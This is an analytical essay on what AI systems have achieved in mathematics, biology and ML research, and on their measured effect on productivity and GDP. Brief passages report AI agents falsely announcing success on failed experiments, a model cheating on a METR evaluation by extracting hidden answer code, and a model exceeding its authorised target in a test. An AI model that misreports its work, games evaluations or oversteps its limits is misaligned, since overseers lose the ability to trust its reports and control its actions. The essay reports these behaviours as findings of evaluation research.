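AI results can also depend on older human work. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If Witten is right, the AI did work that more people could have done, within a programme that a person had already designed. That is still a large gain in output, but it comes from numbers and speed and is little evidence of better ideas. Witten guesses that the other half of the problem, where no such programme exists, is "pretty far off".

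(Five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after confirming that the Lean code addresses the right problem. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the five say they do not fully understand.)

With the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge's contribution is harder to separate from Claude's. Alpöge is an expert, and according to Quanta Magazine, his guidance was probably necessary, unlike in other recent cases. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admits he is presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

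Working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same theorem and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If the proof is correct, Claude brought the result forward by months rather than decades.

A dispute in biology raises the same question. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

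If the group is right, judging what Claude added would require knowing whether Claude would have found the system without the group's findings, and how much later the group would have found it without Claude. Epoch's Erdős test addresses the first question for mathematics, because nobody knew a solution to any of the conjectures when Epoch chose them and the agents could not consult anyone. Researchers could run a similar test for the enzyme by withholding the Copenhagen findings from Claude and checking whether it still reached the same conclusion. Until someone does this, the case supports the view that Claude can help biologists finish a discovery, but it is weak evidence that Claude can make one alone.

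### Good engineering, rejected research

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes two case studies. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out much the same.

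Two cases are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own way of tackling the question. Stronger models have also come out since. Even so, the agents could do the technical work, which takes up much of a machine-learning researcher's week, but did not produce research that a specialist would accept.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe building a system of six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, and trying four times to get a complete machine-learning paper out of it. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper, and a conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it.

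Trehan and Chopra list six reasons for the trouble. The agents fell back on methods that were common in their training data, even when the plan called for something else. When an idea proved hard to implement, they drifted towards an easier one. They lost track of earlier decisions in long tasks, and they lacked an experienced researcher's practical knowledge of the field. They also designed weak experiments and announced success when an experiment had plainly failed.

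The models date from 2025, so some of this has probably improved. The false announcements help to explain why mathematics has gone so much better. When an agent wrongly claims to have proved a theorem, Lean rejects the proof and the agent can try again, but a poor experiment still produces a number, and the agent can't tell from the number that the experiment was poor.

Agents have probably passed their developers in the speed and quantity of their engineering work (Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts). Judging by these six attempts, they are worse than a competent researcher at research on AI itself. It is unclear how much this slows the improvement of AI, since better engineering may help a lot even if people supply the ideas.

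### Choosing questions and judging answers

People chose most of the famous problems, often more than a century ago. Experts are sure to care about the answer to a problem that has survived so long. Most research questions carry no such assurance, and a researcher who picks dull ones will produce little of value, however good the proofs are.

The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures". Several mathematicians, however, suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the October release. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

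In a clearer example, Anthropic staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis some months before Alpöge's success. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeros that nobody had requested. According to Anthropic, it offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American reports that the people involved did little more than encourage Claude. In the same article, Sutherland calls this further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it. Claude recognised that a by-product of its failed attempt was worth keeping, which is a modest form of choosing a question, because people had still chosen the subject.

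OpenAI chose what to publish, which makes all this harder to assess. It released the prompts for only ten of the October proofs. It has not listed the thousands of problems on which the model failed, although Sutherland has asked it to. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the model does better on some kinds of question than others, or whether its failures have anything in common. The claim that 90 of the solved problems are among the 500 most important open ones also relies on a ranking that AI systems produced.

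Someone then has to decide which results matter. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about how the papers he looked at cited other people's work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. A specialist who spent a week on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts would need about fifteen working years to read them all.

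Proof checkers can handle the part of this work that concerns correctness, but they can't distinguish a manuscript with an idea worth spending a career on from a technical exercise. Perhaps chatbots will learn to do this, but there is no mechanical test of importance to train them on, and so far people do most of it. The chatbots' developers, and certainly mathematicians as a group, are still better at judging importance.

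### Laboratories and published papers

*Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more complete attempts in medicine. The system read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed making certain cells in the retina better at clearing away debris. It suggested drugs, people tested them in the laboratory, and the system analysed the data and chose the next experiment. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease.

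Robin therefore did most of the intellectual work in a cycle of research, which is more than an assistant would need to do. But the evidence came from cells in a dish. Many drugs that work in cells fail in patients, so the result is a reasonable treatment candidate that is still far from being a cure.

For science as a whole, the best evidence comes from publication records. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed papers from three large online collections and estimated from the wording which scientists had begun to use language models. Those scientists then posted about a third more papers in one collection and over 50% more in the other two. The gains were larger for non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the help was with writing. Polished prose also stopped being a reliable sign of a good paper.

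Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million papers for their study *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Most of the period covered predates chatbots, so the AI was often a specialised program for analysing data. The scientists who took up AI first may also have been ambitious ones with large laboratories, who would have published more anyway.

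About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and Quanta Magazine considers this a substantial underestimate of the share that use it. But the number of papers is a poor measure of intellectual output, because a chatbot could help a scientist split one finding into three papers without adding any knowledge.

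## What chatbots have added to the economy so far

Much of the best evidence on how AI affects paid work comes from software, because programmers took up AI earlier than most professions and their tools record nearly everything they do. People write much more code with AI, but a program's length is a poor guide to its value. The gains in finished products are much smaller, and gains in company profits or national statistics are hard to find.

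### Individual programmers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

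The sample was only 16 programmers, and the plausible range for the extra time they took with AI was 2 to 39 per cent. They also knew their code so well that an assistant could add little. The tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed, by about 40 percentage points, matters more today because many claims about AI and productivity still rely on users' own reports.

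METR repeated the study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

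Keeping tasks out of the experiment can hide a large gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out, the experiment would measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

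METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The median reported speedup was larger, at 3 times.

Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days. But the researcher would never have spent two days on it, and the chart may barely improve the project. Someone who thinks of such tasks when answering a survey will report a large gain, even if the important parts of the job take as long as before.

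Respondents also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which the programmers in the trial got badly wrong. The survey's respondents estimated their own gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time METR was measuring a slowdown in other people in its trial. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least ten times, but could find public work by only two. It concluded that both had overstated the value they added.

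(The sample may exaggerate the gains too. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts are probably more likely to answer a long survey about AI.)

In the trial, programmers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast. If people now overestimate by the same ratio, a reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times is really about 0.9 to 1.3 times. This correction is rough, because there is no particular reason for the ratio to have stayed the same and the tools have improved a great deal. But the survey is compatible with an average gain well below two times.

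### From code to products

Records of what programmers produce don't depend on their memory. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review and then added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 merged pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

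Not all of this came from AI. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change in co-workers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. The gain was only about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, but grew over months of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general trends at the company.

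By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Yet each person produced about twice as much at most, far short of the tenfold increase that share might suggest. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much more gets done, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of its code.

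The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The company also did not have to undo changes more often. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automatic review spread to 84 per cent. The study by He and colleagues had no direct measure of the added code's value.

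The company was also unusually well suited to AI, since it paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment. Adopting AI raised output there by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A bank or an airline with decades-old software might therefore gain less.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked code through more of the steps between writing it and getting it to users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. There were three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Adopting all three had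 the following effects.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A 180 per cent rise in commits therefore led to only a 30 per cent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and launching the product, at about their old speed.

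On these figures, though, the average release contains about thirteen times as many new lines of code as before. Counting releases understates the gain if the extra lines add features that people want, but if AI simply writes longer code for the same features, most of those lines add no value.

Demirer and colleagues examined whether people use the new software, with data from four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. User reviews did not keep pace with the number of new apps either, according to MIT Sloan's September summary of the work. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data fit both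 explanations.

Low use is good evidence that the extra apps have added little. It is weaker evidence about software as a whole, because people have limited time to spend on apps, and a better banking app may not attract new customers. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, such as a much better stock management system that a retailer could build with AI.

### Firms

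Executives might notice productivity gains from AI that don't show up in app stores. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), gives an average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent. Even if that average covers all firms, not just those that reported an effect, the gain is about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

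The same executives expect a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

Light use explains some of this. American employees in the survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If an employee works 40 hours and gets twice as much done in those 1.8 hours, total output rises by 4.5 per cent. A typical gain would be well below that, and an executive could easily miss a gain of 1 per cent among everything else that affects a firm over three years. Executives who reported no effect may therefore often have seen one too small to notice. Agents can raise output beyond this limit because they keep working while the employee does something else, but the survey ended in January 2026, before the strongest agents came out.

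*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a later McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Eighty per cent thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent credited it with any part of their organisation's profits before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 per cent credited it with at least 5 per cent of those profits and called its impact significant, and this share had not grown either. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has no obvious motive to understate the effect.

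People often exaggerate in self-reports, which probably explains some of the difference between 80 and 37 per cent. But employees can also make real gains that don't increase the firm's output. Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to write a contract in two hours instead of three. The firm produces more only if the lawyer spends the spare hour on something a client wants, rather than going home early or adding ten pages to a memo.

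Profits are also an imperfect measure of output. An accountancy firm that halves its costs with AI makes more profit, but if every firm does the same, they compete by cutting fees until profits are roughly back where they started, and clients get the benefit. Profits could therefore stay flat while the industry produces more. Profits can also rise without any increase in total output, as when a firm uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from a rival.

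The gains from AI may also be delayed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms use AI widely but shallowly, mainly by paying for subscriptions. They see a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, probably because AI-driven improvements take time to bring in revenue. The term goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, according to Fortune, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Either a delay or a small effect would explain the surveys, and executives' answers from a single year aren't enough to distinguish between them.

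### National statistics

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6 per cent reported in headlines is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace.

Productivity growth looks more promising over a longer period. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Over almost seven years, the extra 0.7 points a year make an hour of work about 5 per cent more productive than it would have been at the earlier rate, which is worth a great deal of money in an economy as large as that of the United States.

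AI can't explain all of the improvement in productivity since 2019. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years into the period, and the pandemic changed who worked, where they worked and which businesses survived. Productivity grew 2.1 per cent over the latest year, no faster than the average since 2019. If AI were now driving the improvement, growth should have sped up as the models got better and more people used them.

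These figures also change after publication, by amounts larger than the effect that executives report. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for 2024 and most of 2025 but left its estimates of output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. The figure for the latest quarter will probably change too, because on 25 November the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, as RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports. If the estimate of hours doesn't change, productivity growth should rise by roughly one percentage point for the quarter and about a quarter of a point over the year.

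Labour productivity also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder. If orders pick up and a factory runs its machines for 16 hours a day instead of 12, output per hour of work may rise although nobody has invented anything. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series meant to remove this effect by subtracting from TFP an estimate of how intensively firms use their labour and capital. Longer hours per employee serve as a sign that firms are also pushing people and machines harder in ways that nobody measures directly.

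This gives a better estimate of technical progress, but it doesn't isolate AI. The series is a remainder, so as well as AI it includes better management, new drugs, better oil drilling, and every error in measuring the other terms. To isolate AI's effect, statisticians would need to compare industries or firms that differ in their use of AI and in little else. Such firms are hard to find because more productive firms were already more likely to use AI, as Yotzov and colleagues found.

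National figures can still help rule out large effects. If chatbots had added two or three percentage points a year to American productivity growth, the total would be far above 2.1 per cent unless growth from other sources had fallen sharply. But an effect of 0.1 or 0.3 points would be impossible to detect in these figures.

### What GDP misses

People who use a free chatbot get a benefit that isn't counted in GDP. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, which is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay. If someone would have paid $30 for help with a letter to a landlord and gets it free, the surplus is $30.

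One way to measure a chatbot's value to its users is to offer them money to give it up for a month. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University has used this method for free online services. A person who refuses $10 but accepts $20 values a month of the service at between $10 and $20. The offer should be real for at least some participants, so that people who exaggerate risk missing out on money they would have accepted.

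Hypothetical questions produce much more extreme answers. The median worker in METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of AI's value, since some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary. Much of the benefit of AI at work also goes to the employer, so employees' answers may not reflect it.

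By a rough calculation, consumer surplus would have to be large to change the overall picture. If 200 million Americans each valued chatbots at $500 a year more than they paid, the total surplus would be $100 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. For the surplus to reach 3 per cent of GDP, they would have to value chatbots at an average of $4,500 a year above the price. Some heavy users may well do so, but that seems a lot for someone who uses a chatbot only twice a week.

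GDP has always left out benefits of this kind, including most of what people gain from search engines. If a chatbot replaces a search engine, only the improvement is new. The missing benefit adds to the case for chatbots, but comparing all of it with ordinary GDP growth would exaggerate their contribution.

In some cases chatbots make people better off while lowering GDP. A family that replaces a $40-an-hour tutor with a free chatbot spends less, so measured output falls, even if the child learns just as much. Something similar may be happening with business software. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. Statisticians generally value software that a firm writes for itself at the cost of writing it. If a firm spends $20,000 building a program instead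 of $100,000 buying one, measured investment is $80,000 lower even though the firm has the same tool.

### The revenue of AI companies

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than any of these measures of output. The company that He and colleagues studied is a good example of why, because they had data on both its AI spending and its output. In July 2025 it spent $42 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By April 2026 it spent $856, about twenty times as much. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so the cost of Claude Code per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19.

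Anthropic's revenue from this customer therefore grew about twelve times as fast as the customer's output, even if we generously assume that every pull request was worth as much as before. Some of the twentyfold rise was also revenue moving from one AI company to another, because developers switched to Claude Code from Cursor, which the customer later dropped.

Spending twenty times as much on AI for a fairly modest gain may still have been sensible. If a developer costs the company $12,000 a month, $856 is about 7 per cent of that, so AI pays for itself once it makes the developer's work 7 per cent more valuable. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs were already limiting their use of AI, but most planned to invest more.

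Even revenue from satisfied customers doesn't measure added output. If an accountancy firm sells $10 million of services a year and pays outside bookkeepers $1 million, it might replace them with an AI service at the same price. The AI company gains $1 million in revenue and the bookkeepers lose the same amount. The firm's clients get the same accounts for the same fees, so GDP doesn't change. It will rise if the bookkeepers find other productive work, but the size of that gain depends on the work they find and has no fixed relation to what the AI company charged.

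Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can also count the same money twice. If a customer pays $10 for an app and the app's maker pays $8 of that to the developer of the underlying model, the two companies report a total of $18 in revenue.

Revenue can understate the benefit of chatbots as well as overstate it. A $20 subscription that saves a small business $500 of work is worth far more than its price, and competition between AI companies may keep prices low however useful the models become. Revenue is still evidence that customers expect some benefit. Renewals after a year of use are stronger evidence than first purchases, because those customers have had time to see what the tools do for them.

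## What the limits of chatbots show about AGI

Chatbots have settled famous problems in mathematics, but their effect on productivity is still too small to find in national statistics. An AGI would also be software that people use at work, so perhaps it would achieve a lot in a few fields while adding little to the economy as a whole. Whether that follows depends on why chatbots have raised productivity so little.

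### Four explanations

Some people expect chatbots' remaining weaknesses to disappear soon because measured abilities have risen so quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Much of the recent alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that AI capabilities at the company were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check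 this.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text, as chatbots do, will never model the world well enough to plan in it, however large the system is. If he is right, AGI would need a new method, and chatbots are a poor guide to when it will come.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", see the limits mainly in firms and institutions. A hospital can't hand its diagnoses over to software, even an AGI, until regulators approve it, insurers cover it and doctors reorganise their work around it.

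One could also argue that we can learn very little about AGI from chatbots, because AGI by definition can't have the faults that hold them back. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines starts from a definition in the same way.

If the limits are temporary, or if LeCun is right, the poor economic record of chatbots is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but not about its effects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, growth would rise slowly even if AGI arrived next year. Different explanations may be right for different limits, so it helps to consider each limit separately.

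### Reliability over long tasks

A system is reliable over long tasks if it nearly always finishes jobs whose steps depend on one another, which is much harder than getting single steps right. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish the job about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). To finish 80 per cent of such jobs, it would have to get each step right about 98.9 per cent of the time.

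LeCun has argued that if every word a language model writes has a small chance of going wrong, a long answer almost certainly goes wrong somewhere. This assumes that mistakes are never fixed. If an agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right can catch and fix half its errors, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 per cent, and it finishes 60 per cent of 20-step jobs. Agents that write software can run it, see that it fails and try again, which is one reason they can now work for hours.

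METR measures reliability by comparing AI with people. It pays skilled programmers to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. (Neither is the time the agent spends working, which is usually much shorter.)

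In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is just over three hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, though other accounts give four.

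So the task has to be about five times shorter for the agent to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the ratio was much the same for GPT-5 in 2025, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Both horizons have grown quickly, but the ratio between them has hardly fallen.

Many jobs need a success rate far above 80 per cent. On the curve that METR fits to its results, each fourfold increase in a model's odds of success shortens the task by the same factor. Mythos Preview has even odds on tasks of 16 hours and odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on tasks of 3 hours. At 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, the length falls to about 34 minutes, and at 99 per cent to about four minutes. The last figure is only an extrapolation, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

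The failures are concentrated in particular tasks, though. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent reliably completes can depend on it for those, so it is more useful than a success rate of about 50% suggests. But running it again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

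In a November 2026 test of office work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have been right about 91 per cent of the time on each attempt. A firm that can't tell which answers are wrong still has to check them all.

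Some of the successes on such tests are also less impressive than they look. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon was hard to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

### Reliability in real jobs

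*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI's own figures for real work are much less impressive. In October, its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research jobs without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For four-to-eight-hour jobs, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

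In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters have been looking at the wrong figures. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding figures projected from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as high. Naam's OpenAI figure is already adjusted in the agents' favour to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

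Part of this gap comes from how METR measures time. The people it hires are new to each project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects the messiness of real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, while a real job may involve asking a colleague what a request means.

Even so, OpenAI's figures support the view that the limits are temporary. Agents did better on jobs of four to eight hours in October than on jobs of two to four hours in March. So at a given success rate, the length of job they could handle more than doubled in seven months, unless the staff had started giving them easier jobs. Naam finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. Both could be true if agents become able to complete longer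 jobs some of the time before they can complete short ones reliably.

The same figures are evidence against blaming only firms and institutions. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, so neither reluctance nor a small budget explains why more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs still needed human help. Caution may still explain why a bank gets little from AI.

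### Learning from experience on the job

Skilled employees learn lastingly from experience, which means they get better at their jobs by doing them and keep the improvement without being taught again. An accountant who learns in January that a client always files expenses late will still know it in June, and will probably handle similar clients better too.

Chatbots mostly can't do this, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory. Developers normally stop adjusting a model after training. During a conversation, the model uses the text in front of it, but the conversation doesn't change the model.

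Many products work around this by saving notes and adding them to the text the model reads next time. That works well for facts, such as the client's late expenses, but less well for skill, because an experienced editor couldn't write down everything that makes her good at editing, and an agent that read her notes would still have to apply them. Developers can also train the next model on records of what agents did, but then the agent doesn't improve until that model is released.

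Models now learn quickly within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly with puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra took about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This result counts against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen. LeCun could reply that today's systems combine text prediction with reinforcement learning and tools, so he may still be right about the limits of text prediction alone.

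But an employee's advantage builds up over months. METR compares agents with a new employee or an outside contractor, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. An agent that never gets beyond the level of an excellent new employee could still be worth a lot to a firm, though it would be worth less in jobs where most of the value comes from knowing the firm, its customers and its past mistakes.

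### Judgement about what is worth doing

Judgement here means choosing which of many possible tasks is worth the effort, and recognising whether the result is good when there is no answer to check it against. Developers find judgement hard to train because nobody can assess it quickly.

In November, METR tested judgement more directly in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

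The first task sets a high standard, because METR's staff design such tests professionally and many skilled programmers would also fail to impress them. But it is fair to compare the models with specialists, because AGI has to do each job as well as the people who do it now.

OpenAI's staff see a similar gap. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people in the company's research division, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. Yet researchers said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought that they were better than the models at choosing promising directions. One was "not at all sure" (in translation) that this would last, and another credited an agent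 with important ideas.

Companies sometimes use "judgement" to mean something narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can have more confidence in the model's judgement, and cites a test in which the model never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. Staying within limits is important, but a very obedient assistant may still not know which work is worth doing.

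The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a reputation for lacking this kind of sense. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would mark highly. This is one writer's verdict, though he says most feedback from other users was also negative. If he is right, judgement doesn't automatically improve with problem-solving ability, and a newer model can have worse judgement than an older one.

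### Unevenness across tasks

Chatbots' ability relative to people varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models. Both tasks are part of the same company's work, and an outsider might think them about equally technical.

Differences across the whole economy are probably much larger. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon is 16 hours in programming and a hundred times shorter in another field, its horizon there is about ten minutes.

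People who think the limits are temporary see even a hundredfold gap as a short delay. Closing it takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, from different starting points. But this calculation holds only if the weak fields improve as fast as programming did, and progress may be much slower where answers can't be checked automatically.

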